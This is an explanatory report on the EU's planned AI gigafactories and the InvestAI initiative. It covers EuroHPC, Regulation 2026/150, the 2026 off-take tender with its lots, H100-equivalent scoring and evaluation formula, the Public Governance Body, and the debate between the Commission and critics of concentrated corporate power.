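# The EU's AI gigafactories and InvestAI: public money for large-scale AI computing

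## The EU's AI factories, gigafactories and InvestAI fund

AI gigafactories are very large computing centres for artificial intelligence that the European Union wants private consortia to build on its territory, with the EU and national governments as guaranteed customers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. A tender for up to seven opened on 30 July 2026, but none exists yet. They would add to the AI factories, a network of smaller, publicly owned centres that the EU has been setting up since 2024. The Commission says it wants to give European researchers, companies and public bodies large-scale computing power and make them less dependent on suppliers outside the EU, most of which are American.

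### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a general model to a particular use, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. All three consist mostly of multiplication and addition. Developers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

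Ordinary processors are too slow for the job, so developers use accelerators, chips that perform thousands of these operations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 roughly 8,000 years. It would take 24,000 of them about four months, and 100,000 about one month if the larger cluster lost no efficiency.

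During training, the chips also have to work as one machine. Each holds part of the model or the data, and they must exchange results at every step before the next can begin, so a slow connection leaves costly hardware idle. Frontier developers, which train models close to the most capable in existence, therefore put tens of thousands of accelerators in one building or in a few buildings with very fast links. Inference can be spread over many sites because each answer needs only a single chip or a small group of them, though a popular model may need more computing to run over its lifetime than it did to train.

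### EuroHPC and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is in charge of the tender. The EU and national governments use it to buy supercomputers together. According to its slides for prospective bidders, EuroHPC has existed since 2018. It is based in Luxembourg, and its board consists of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. Some of those states, such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, are outside the EU.

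EuroHPC had procured 12 supercomputers by April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The largest for AI is JUPITER, in Germany, at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one H100 chip, and the gigafactory tender uses the same unit for capacity. JUPITER is among the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

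An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer equipped for AI, together with the data, training and technical help that people need to use it. EuroHPC gained the power to set up AI factories in July 2024. According to Europalov's *EUs handlingsplan for kunstig intelligens i Europa*, it chose seven consortia in December 2024 and six more in March 2025. The number has since grown to 19. Another 13 places have an "antenna", a support office without a supercomputer of its own, whose users work remotely on an AI factory in another country. Start-ups and small firms get the support free. In April 2025, when there were 13 factories, the Commission put total investment in EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

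### From the Paris announcement to the expressions of interest

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Most of the €200 billion total was private money. She told the summit that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion under a private campaign, the EU AI Champions Initiative, and that InvestAI would add €50 billion. The total included a new €20 billion European fund for gigafactories.

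The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a fund that would pay for four gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. The fund would have layers of shares with different risks and returns, and the EU budget would reduce the risk for the other investors. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing programmes: Horizon Europe, which funds research, the Digital Europe Programme, and InvestEU, which backs investments with guarantees. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. Von der Leyen compared the partnership to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

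Two months later, on 9 April, the European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). The plan now provided for "up to 5" gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, compared with at most 25,000 in the best-equipped AI factories. The Commission expected the gigafactories to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. On the same day, it invited consortia to come forward informally and promised an official call in the last quarter of 2025.

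The informal round closed on 20 June with 76 expressions of interest, for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). None was a formal application. The respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total, about six times what five gigafactories of 100,000 chips would hold. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion. She cautioned that this "does not mean that all of them will materialise" (Euronews, 2025).

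A later European Commission overview page lists 77 proposals, with the same 60 sites and 16 countries. The page is unreliable on other details (it dates the InvestAI announcement to 9 February, two days before the summit speech), so the original notice's figure of 76 is better.

### Regulation 2026/150

EuroHPC's founding regulation, from 2021, did not provide for centres of this size and ownership. The Commission proposed an amendment on 15 July 2025, and it entered into force on 20 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), is the legal basis for everything that has followed. Its preamble justifies the new category on the grounds that the most advanced AI factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models", while the next frontier models are expected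 to need at least three to four times as many top processors. The regulation defines a gigafactory as a large-scale facility with enough capacity for the full life cycle of very large models, from development to large-scale inference.

The EU may cover up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match what it pays. The consortium finances the rest, along with the running costs. In answers for member states, EuroHPC JU applied the same 17% cap to the national share and explained that eligible costs include chips, storage, networking and cooling for the racks, but not the data centre building. So for every €1 billion of computing equipment, the EU and the host country could contribute up to €170 million each, leaving the consortium to find at least €660 million, plus the cost of the building.

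Under the regulation, the EU and the states can either contribute to the purchase of the equipment or guarantee to buy computing time of equivalent value. Either way, they receive computing time in proportion to the money they put in. The EU's share is free for public bodies, EU-funded research and the innovation work of small and growing firms. EuroHPC may also award some of it, through a competition, to European projects that develop open frontier models.

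A government that wants to host a gigafactory must commit its share of the funding before the call opens. EuroHPC said a country that had not yet adopted its 2026 budget could make a provisional commitment and confirm it six weeks before bids were due. Governments could also use money left from their EU pandemic recovery fund grants if they transferred it to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. EuroHPC's governing board picks the winners, with advice from independent experts and a financial institution.

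### The tender and its moving deadlines

EuroHPC opened the official call on 30 July 2026, well after the promised date. In early December 2025, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) had reported a postponement to the beginning of 2026, and EuroHPC was then planning for "February 2026 or later". The launch notice, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), set a deadline of 12 November, with winners expected to be chosen in early 2027 and operations to begin within 18 months. The tender covers up to four smaller gigafactories in Lot 1 and up to three larger ones in Lot 2. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reported that eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. They included France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but not the Netherlands or Luxembourg, where EuroHPC is based.

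In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC gave the two lots separate deadlines, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It extended the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and kept the larger lot's deadline at 3 December 2026. Anyone who had already entered a bid or a draft in the system, for either lot, had to start the submission again.

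On 30 November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) gave a new deadline of 30 December, which matches neither date in EuroHPC's notice.

### Money announced, expected and committed

The tender is usually described as worth €30 billion, with up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion or more from private investors. The public figure is based on the maximum for each site. A smaller gigafactory can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and a larger one can receive twice as much in each. If EuroHPC filled all seven places, the EU would contribute up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Member states have to match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion.

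Only the €1 billion is firm. The think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that this money belongs to the EU budget that runs until 2027, while the €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have yet to agree. The tender also uses only the purchase option, so even the €1 billion is a promise to buy computing time from a gigafactory once it is working.

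| Sum | What it refers to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | All AI investment under InvestAI, including €150 billion of private pledges | Announced, February 2025 |
| €20 billion | InvestAI fund for gigafactories | Announced, February 2025 |
| Over €230 billion | Investment that respondents to the informal call said they were ready to make | Non-binding, June 2025 |
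| Over €20 billion | Private investment in the tender's gigafactories | Expected |
| €4 billion, plus national matching | EU purchases of computing time, second phase | Dependent on the next EU budget |
| €1 billion | EU purchases of computing time, first phase | Committed |
| At least €1 billion | National matching for the first phase | Required; some governments still had to submit commitments in November |

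### What became of the InvestAI fund

The €20 billion fund announced in February 2025 has gradually dropped out of the plan. The April Action Plan described an "InvestAI Facility", still to be developed with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, which would draw in private money alongside grants and guarantees. ERA Portal Austria's *EC and EIB sign Memorandum of Understanding to support AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that the Commission and the bank signed a memorandum of understanding on 4 December 2025, though the Commission's overview page gives the date as 22 October. No commitment of money to a fund was announced at the time. According to the EIB's *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories* (2025), the bank would provide advice and "possible financing". The bank began with advice, offering within two weeks to help consortia make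 their proposals fit for lenders. EuroHPC JU's *European Investment Bank (EIB) Project Advisory Support for AI Gigafactories* (2025) restricted this service to a few mature projects.

Regulation 2026/150 does not create such a fund either. It caps the EU's regular contribution to EuroHPC at €4.12 billion for all its work, including supercomputers and quantum computers, though the EU may add more if others match it. The regulation mentions InvestEU only in a clause about investment agreements that a consortium might sign with it. EuroHPC's launch notice of July 2026 does not mention InvestAI, and it now presents "more than €20 billion" as the amount that private investors should contribute.

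Official descriptions have been slow to change. In May 2026, *InvestAI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still described a new €20 billion European fund. The Commission's overview page was updated after the tender opened, but it keeps the older promise that €20 billion "will be mobilised" from private investors, the EU, the EIB and national budgets together.

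## How the 2026 gigafactory tender works

The EU and national governments will use the tender to buy computing time at gigafactories that private consortia have yet to build. EuroHPC JU published the specifications in July 2026. It extended the deadline for Lot 1 in November but did not change the content of the specifications, which still apply to both lots.

### The off-take model

An off-take contract is a promise to buy a set amount of future output at an agreed price. Wind farm developers often sign one before they build, because banks lend more readily against a guaranteed income. In the gigafactory tender, the output is computing time, and the main public buyers are the EU and the host country.

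1. A consortium submits a bid with a site, a financing plan and hourly prices for computing time.
2. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs a framework contract with each winner, on behalf of the EU and the governments taking part. At the same time it signs a first "specific contract", which contains the budget for the initial phase.
3. The consortium has up to 18 months to build the site and install the first chips. The site must pass a technical audit before it opens.
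4. Payments start when the site opens and continue for five years. Under the preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the operator can claim payment every quarter for the services it delivered in that quarter.

The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and participating states match its share, so public purchases cover at most about a third of that cost. If the national offers for a site exceed the EU's amount, the governments reduce them to match. A government that wants extra computing time can pay more, but the EU's state aid rules then apply to the excess. The consortium pays for everything else. EuroHPC JU estimates that developing, deploying and operating a gigafactory will take an investment of at least €4–5 billion.

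EuroHPC JU had earlier considered paying up front. In a 2025 draft, it proposed grants for up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with guaranteed purchases of computing time as another option. In its later answers for member states, it still planned to let each consortium choose between an upfront contribution and an off-take contract. Money paid over five years is worth less to a builder than the same amount paid up front, so EuroHPC JU intended to make the two options equal in value by raising the off-take total to reflect the project's cost of capital, the return that its lenders and investors require.

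The final specifications contain only the off-take option and cap the purchase cost at 17%, with no such increase. For a consortium whose capital costs 10% a year, €200 million in five equal year-end payments is worth about €152 million on opening day. Taxpayers are better protected than under a grant because they pay nothing for a site that never opens. The consortium has to raise the full cost of construction itself and can use the public contract only to reassure its lenders.

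The amount of computing time the money buys depends on the prices in the winning bid. The EU and the participating states would together spend €400 million on a large site in its first phase. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour for one H100-equivalent, they would get 200 million hours, enough to keep about 4,600 H100-equivalents running around the clock for five years. That is 11% of the capacity of a site with the minimum 40,000 H100-equivalents. At €1 an hour, the share would be 23%.

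Public users will share the machine with the operator's commercial customers. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large general-purpose model, the consortium must make its best efforts to give public users priority access to a single undivided block of chips. Both sides must agree on the arrangements.

### Who can bid

Every bid needs a coordinator under EU control and a host country that has committed money. Other consortium members can come from a long list of eligible countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Large cloud companies can take part as customers under an exemption from some of the sovereignty rules. EuroHPC prefers each consortium to set up a dedicated company before it bids, but does not require it.

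The entry requirements are modest for projects of this size. A consortium's members need a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year. Within the last three years, they must have built at least one AI facility or data centre with 5 megawatts (MW) of power for computing, and operated one of that size. They must also have earned at least €5 million from such services over the three years. A finished gigafactory is supposed to have 120 or 150 MW, which is 24 or 30 times the 5 MW needed to qualify. Experience at a larger scale earns a consortium extra points in the evaluation but is not required.

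### Two lots, two phases

The medium-sized gigafactories in Lot 1 and the large ones in Lot 2 would all open at a fraction of their final size and expand later.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
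| EU money for each, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for each, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Ceiling on EU and national purchases from each | €1 billion | €2 billion |
| EU money for the whole lot, phase 1 | €400 million | €600 million |
| EU money for the whole lot, phase 2 | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

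The contracts legally commit the EU only to the €1 billion for phase 1. Before it can spend the €4 billion for phase 2, member states and the European Parliament must agree on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and on the programmes under it, and the EU must set up a successor to EuroHPC. A financing decision and a work programme have to follow. Each consortium must also have met the objectives in its contract. National funding is also firm for phase 1 and only indicative for phase 2.

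At the minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. The public money committed so far therefore supports a little over a third of the planned capacity. Consortia must commit further ahead than the EU does, because every bid must include a binding roadmap to the full size. Their 12 months to complete the expansion start only once the additional public money is available. If the next EU budget contains no such money, the EU's purchases end with phase 1.

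The 17% cap also means that a consortium must spend a great deal on equipment to receive the full amount. For a large site in phase 1 the sum is:

€200 million ÷ 0.17 = €1.18 billion of computing equipment

Over both phases, a large gigafactory would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the maximum of €1 billion from the EU, and a medium one would need €2.9 billion to receive €500 million. The €5.9 billion is more than EuroHPC's rough minimum of €4–5 billion for an entire gigafactory. A large site costing €5 billion could get at most €850 million from the EU, even if all of it went on computing equipment. The €4 billion for phase 2 is therefore a maximum, and the winners may receive less whatever happens to the budget.

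A gigafactory can also consist of several sites in one or more countries, as long as at least one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. For example, a site of that size in one member state and a site of 50,000 in another would together qualify as a large gigafactory. If only one of the two sites reaches 75,000, EuroHPC divides the EU's money in proportion to the number of chips at each. If both do, it splits the money equally. Several governments can pool their contributions to match the EU's. These rules make it easier for smaller countries to take part, but two linked sites are less useful for a very large training run than one site with the same total capacity.

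### From H100-equivalents to actual chips

To convert different chips into H100-equivalents, EuroHPC gives each model an index score, with the Nvidia H100 at 1.00, and multiplies the score by the number of chips. Google's Ironwood TPU scores 3.34 and AMD's MI455X scores 6.80. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a Nvidia system with 72 chips in one rack, scores 7.26 per chip. A consortium that chose Vera Rubin would therefore need far fewer chips than the headline numbers suggest:

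100,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 7.26 = about 13,800 chips

25,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 7.26 = about 3,400 chips

The first figure corresponds to 192 racks and the second to 48. The next table gives the same conversion for all four minimum sizes and also covers the two generations of Nvidia systems between the H100 and Vera Rubin.

| Minimum capacity | H100 (score 1.00) | GB200 NVL72 (3.44) | GB300 NVL72 (4.55) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (7.26) |
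|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, phase 1 | 25,000 | 7,300 | 5,500 | 3,400 |
| Large, phase 1 | 40,000 | 11,600 | 8,800 | 5,500 |
| Medium, phase 2 | 75,000 | 21,800 | 16,500 | 10,300 |
| Large, phase 2 | 100,000 | 29,100 | 22,000 | 13,800 |

The right-hand column is the most realistic, because EuroHPC expects bidders to install the latest chips on the market and designed the scoring to favour those chips.

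The index comes from manufacturers' specifications. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, from 32 bits down to 4, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. For each length, EuroHPC combines the chip's speed at arithmetic with the speed at which it can fetch data from memory:

P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C)

Here C is the number of operations per second, BW is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. The constant f, set at 0.001, accounts for the chip reusing data it has already fetched. A chip that is slow at either arithmetic or memory access gets a low P, however fast it is at the other. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average of P across number formats, with 5% for 32-bit, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit, and divides it by the H100's result.

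The weighting favours newer chips. Performance with 4-bit numbers makes up 22.5% of the index, and the newest chips are fastest with these numbers. The H100 scores nothing on that part because it has no native support for them. However, developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference and still do most training with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A gigafactory with 13,800 Vera Rubin chips would match 100,000 H100s on the index but would probably be slower in a training run with 16-bit numbers.

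### The change since 2025

In the InvestAI announcement of February 2025, the Commission promised gigafactories with 100,000 of the latest AI chips. The tender keeps that number for large sites but counts it in H100-equivalents, and the H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia had already brought out the generation that includes the GB200 by the time of the announcement. Under the tender's scoring, 100,000 GB200 chips would count as 344,000 H100-equivalents. If "the latest AI chips" meant GB200s, the minimum for a large gigafactory is 29% of what the Commission promised, and the minimum for a medium one is 22%.

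All seven gigafactories could reach their final minimum sizes with about 83,000 Vera Rubin chips in total, fewer than the Commission originally planned for a single gigafactory.

Part of the change comes from how EuroHPC applied Regulation 2026/150. The regulation's preamble refers to three to four times the "number" of top processors in the most powerful AI factories. EuroHPC took JUPITER's 24,000 H100-equivalents as the reference, which gives 72,000 to 96,000, and set the minimums at 75,000 and 100,000. Applying the multiple to performance rather than chip count was reasonable, because users need performance. But it allows a large gigafactory to qualify with 13,800 chips, when the Commission's 2025 action plan already put the best-equipped AI factories at up to 25,000.

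The planned number of sites has grown from four to five and then to seven. Five sites with 100,000 GB200 chips each would still have provided 1.72 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the combined minimum for the seven sites in the tender.

This may not be a straightforward cut. The Commission never named a chip in the announcement, so the size of the reduction depends on what it meant by "latest". If it meant the H100, a large site would not have shrunk at all. The tender also sets no upper limit on capacity, and bidders earn points for exceeding the minimum, up to 200,000 H100-equivalents at a large site, though the EU's maximum payment stays the same.

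The power requirements also leave room for larger sites. EuroHPC seems to have based the 150 MW minimum on H100s, since it allows 1.5 kilowatts for each of 100,000 chips. The AMD MI455X in EuroHPC's list can draw 2.5 kilowatts, but a site would need only about 14,700 of them to match 100,000 H100s. Those chips would use about 37 MW, a quarter of the minimum, before counting other equipment. A consortium that built 150 MW and filled it with current chips would therefore have well over 100,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium could also build less than 150 MW if it justified the lower figure in its bid.

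### What the public buyers get

EuroHPC wants to rent gigafactory services rather than bare chips. It divides these services into three layers, each building on the one below.

- Layer 1 is direct access to the chips, storage and network, with software for sharing the machine among users. It suits research institutes and companies with their own AI engineers.
- Layer 2 adds a ready-made environment for building AI models, including the common programming tools and a way to keep track of experiments. Developers can train and fine-tune models there without managing the machine underneath.
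- Layer 3 consists of finished services. Users get access to AI models that are already running on the site, either open or commercial, and to tools for tasks such as translation or document analysis. EuroHPC intends this layer mainly for public administrations and small firms with no AI developers of their own.

In the first contracts, the public buyers will split their computing time between layers 2 and 3, 50–50 at medium sites and 60–40 at large ones. EuroHPC can depart from this split by up to 10%. The layer 2 share includes any direct access under layer 1, for which the public pays the layer 2 price. In later contracts, the buyers can choose a different split.

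In the initial purchase, 40–50% of the computing time is for using AI without developing models. The preamble of Regulation 2026/150, by contrast, justified gigafactories mainly by the needs of the next frontier models. This allocation does suit the users who get free access under the regulation, many of whom could do little with raw computing power.

### How EuroHPC ranks the bids

The evaluation has two parts. In the first, experts give each bid up to 100 points for each of three criteria:

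- Technical quality counts for 40%. It covers the site, its power supply and network, the services and their trustworthiness, the supply chain, energy efficiency and the consortium's experience. Up to 15 points depend on standard speed tests for training and inference, for which bidders must provide results for both phases.
- Potential impact counts for 20%. This is where most of the points for European sovereignty are.
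- Financial feasibility counts for 40%. Experts look at how much of the money the consortium has secured, who its customers will be and whether its budget is plausible. They concentrate on phase 1, for which the public commitments are firm.

A bid must score at least 60 points on every criterion and reach a minimum on each item within that criterion. One serious weakness, such as a poor grid connection, can therefore eliminate an otherwise strong bid.

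In the second part, EuroHPC combines the result with scores for scale and price:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

X1 is the weighted score from the first part. X2 is the score for scale and services, with up to 50 points for the number of H100-equivalents and up to 50 for service quality. X3 is the score for price. Multiplying out the weights gives each element's contribution to the final score.

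| Element | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Potential impact | 10% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of H100-equivalents | 12.5% |
| Quality of services to public users | 12.5% |
| Price | 25% |

A bid that just meets the minimum gets 5 points for scale in each phase, and the score rises linearly to 25. A large site reaches 25 points with 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 200,000 in phase 2. A medium site needs 50,000 and 100,000.

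For the price score, each consortium quotes an hourly rate per chip for layer 2 and another for layer 3. EuroHPC divides both rates by the chip's index score and averages the results, weighted by the mix it plans to buy. The bid with the lowest average gets 100 points. Every other bid gets 100 times the lowest average divided by its own.

Suppose a consortium bidding for a large site scores 80 for technical quality, 70 for impact and 75 for finance. X1 is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 75 = 76. The consortium offers 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1, which earns 11.7 points, and 150,000 in phase 2, which earns 15. It also gets 40 points for services, so X2 is 66.7. It charges €10 an hour for a Vera Rubin chip with layer 2 services and €14 with layer 3. Divided by 7.26, these prices are €1.38 and €1.93 per H100-equivalent, and their 60–40 weighted average is €1.60. If the cheapest rival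 charges €1.50, X3 is 93.9. The final score is 0.5 × 76 + 0.25 × 66.7 + 0.25 × 93.9, or about 78.1 out of 100.

The formula also determines how size trades off against price. A consortium that promises 200,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2 of a large site, instead of 100,000, gains 5 points in the final score, the same number it would lose by charging 25% more than the cheapest bidder. Doubling a gigafactory could easily cost more than a discount that earns 5 points, so the scoring gives a consortium little reason to build big. EuroHPC also awards these points for an expansion that it has no firm money to support.

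Prices for phase 2 follow from the ones in the bid. EuroHPC adjusts the original price per H100-equivalent for inflation and for changes in what cloud companies charge to rent three advanced chips:

New price = 0.8 × old price × inflation ratio × rental price ratio + 0.2 × old price

If producer prices rose by 5% and rental prices halved, the public buyers would pay 62% of the original price, so they would get most but not all of the benefit of cheaper computing. The formula could also raise the price if rental prices went up, although EuroHPC JU states elsewhere in the specifications that the price per unit of performance will not exceed the original level.

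EuroHPC can select a bid only if the host country has firmly committed money to it, so a bid drops out, whatever its score, if higher-scoring bids in the same country have used up the national budget. Bids that pass the thresholds but do not win go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the governing board can extend by up to another 12. If more EU money becomes available in that time, EuroHPC will offer contracts to the consortia on the list, generally in order of score.

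### The Public Governance Body

Once a gigafactory is running, the governments that pay for it will supervise it through its own Public Governance Body. In the preliminary contract terms from June, EuroHPC JU gave one seat to the Commission and one to each national authority that buys computing time there.

Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the consortium needs the body's approval in advance for three kinds of decision:

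- access agreements with customers from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests;
- major changes to the gigafactory's finances, ownership or control, including a move of critical assets out of the EU;
- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

The body also monitors who uses the site and how the operator screens them. The screening covers all the computing capacity, including any that a large cloud company rents and resells. If the body finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest additional measures". It can also follow the project's financing and ask the operator about planned changes.

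These powers are strongest over foreign control and much weaker over everyday use. A consortium could not, for instance, sell a gigafactory to an American company without the body's consent. In everyday use, the governments are guaranteed only the computing time they have bought, which was 11% of the total in the earlier example. The operator decides how to divide the rest among its commercial customers and what to charge them, because the regulation protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy".

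## Four views of the plan

Most people who have published on the gigafactories agree that Europe relies heavily on American companies for AI. They disagree about whether more computing capacity is the solution, who should control it and how much of it Europeans would use. The main positions are the Commission's case for the plan, a critique of corporate power, doubts about demand, and a proposal for one large European laboratory instead of several sites. These positions partly overlap, and a few people hold more than one.

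### The Commission: European AI on European computers

Von der Leyen presents the gigafactories as a matter of independence. "A European AI is essential for our future independence," she said in her State of the Union address in September 2025, which Open Future quotes at length. Commission officials do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it depends on five premises:

1. AI will matter to most of Europe's industry, science and public services, so Europe must be able to develop it and not only buy it.
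2. This requires very large computing centres in Europe that operate under European law.
3. Private investors will not build enough of them ahead of demand.
4. If governments promise to buy part of the computing time, investors will pay for the rest.
5. Europe can rely on foreign chips for now and reduce that reliance over time.

The Commission believes Europe still has time to compete in AI. Felix Sieker's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) quotes Commission President von der Leyen as telling the Paris summit that "the AI race is far from over" and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". The Commission also has more than the companies that train large models in mind. In its description of the initiative, it expects enormous value from applying AI in industry, universities and public administration, and it calls computing infrastructure the foundation for this.

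European firms can already rent computing power from American cloud companies, but the Commission argues that the machines' location and the law governing them matter as much as their number. "This is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute," said its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. He also said that European industry wants its data "fully protected under European law, without the possibility of third country interference". When the tender opened, Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026).

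Lenders want to see customers before construction, but many European customers may appear only once the capacity exists. The public purchases address this timing problem. EuroHPC JU calls the public purchasers an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment helps the operator raise money, and expects them to be "significantly de-risking" the investment. It promises operators "exceptional revenue predictability" in the tender specifications. If the plan works, each euro of public purchases will come with at least two euros of private investment, and companies will carry most of the commercial risk.

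The tender also allows for slow early demand from Europe by letting global cloud companies act as anchor customers alongside the public buyers, especially in the first phase. A bidder that depends on a few large customers must present a "clear, proportionate, and time-bound strategy" for bringing in more European ones. The Commission thinks interest is strong. Virkkunen called the response to the informal call of 2025 "overwhelming" and well beyond expectations, according to Newsio's *Europe sets its sights on multi-billion-euro gigawatt factories* (2025).

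The Commission intends to manage dependence on foreign chips while it looks for alternatives. It has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware. Technology suppliers may join a consortium but cannot lead it. The Commission hopes that large, predictable orders from gigafactories will eventually encourage European firms to design their own chips. Operators may also have to reserve some purchases for European start-ups and growing firms.

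Many European AI companies support these aims but want stricter rules. The European AI Forum, an association representing more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, wrote to EuroHPC's governing board in March 2026. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the Forum "fully" supported the gigafactories but asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud giant. It also wanted computing time reserved for European users, with prior approval required for anyone else. Otherwise, it warned, Europe would spend billions on "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome".

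### Critics of concentrated power: public money for public AI

Other critics share the worry about the large technology companies but reach a more radical conclusion. They include Open Future, several European academics and the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry. Many of them advocate public AI, meaning infrastructure and models that are accountable to the public, openly accessible and used for public purposes.

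Open Future's initial response was broadly favourable. The day after the Commission published its Action Plan in April 2025, Alek Tarkowski wrote in *From AI Factories to Public Value* (2025) that the plan came close to being a public AI strategy and that its "overall direction is correct". Publicly funded computing could give public bodies more control over a resource that a few companies dominate. Tarkowski's reservations were that the Commission stressed growth and competitiveness over the public interest and had not decided what the computers were for.

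By 2026, the regulation and the tender had settled who would own the sites and how governments would pay, and these choices drew much sharper criticism. The argument has four premises:

1. A handful of companies control the chips, cloud services and leading models, and this concentration of power is the main problem that public policy should address.
2. Control comes from ownership and from the terms of access. A customer who buys a minority of the computing time gets little of it.
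3. Centres of this size need the dominant companies as suppliers, and probably as customers too.
4. By building such centres, Europe commits itself to a kind of AI that suits those companies.

These critics conclude that public money will strengthen the firms the EU wants to depend on less, unless it comes with public ownership, open access or conditions on use.

Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, describe an "unprecedented concentration of power" across every stage of AI, from computing and data to finished applications. They attribute it to the pull of ever larger and more expensive proprietary systems. Before von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, the AI Now Institute asked in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) whether Europe could reverse its dependence on a few dominant companies, and how the market's structure undermines the usual strategies for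 digital independence. If only a company with global sales can recover the cost of large-scale AI, subsidising a European competitor may not change who dominates.

The criticism about control is partly legal. In *The AI Gigafactory*, the University of Amsterdam researchers Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026) describe a roundtable they held with four other experts in March 2026, and conclude that the EU will be "a minority tenant" in infrastructure it helps pay for. Anushka Mittal, one of the participants, argued that sharing the cost with private firms reduces the Commission's ability to decide who gets access and for what. Charlotte Ducuing thought that contracts and investment instruments were poorly suited to shaping demand and access "in a deliberate way".

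Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso, makes the fullest case that the money could end up with the dominant firms. Warso rates the risk of dependence for each layer of technology that a gigafactory needs: high for chips, high to medium for system software, cloud operation and models, and medium for data. Open-source software reduces some of these risks, but an operator that uses Nvidia's chips will usually need Nvidia's proprietary software to get the best out of them. Nvidia also invests in European developers, including Mistral in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany, and helps others adapt their models to its products. Warso concludes that "European AI" can in practice mean firms with European headquarters whose work depends on American hardware and platforms.

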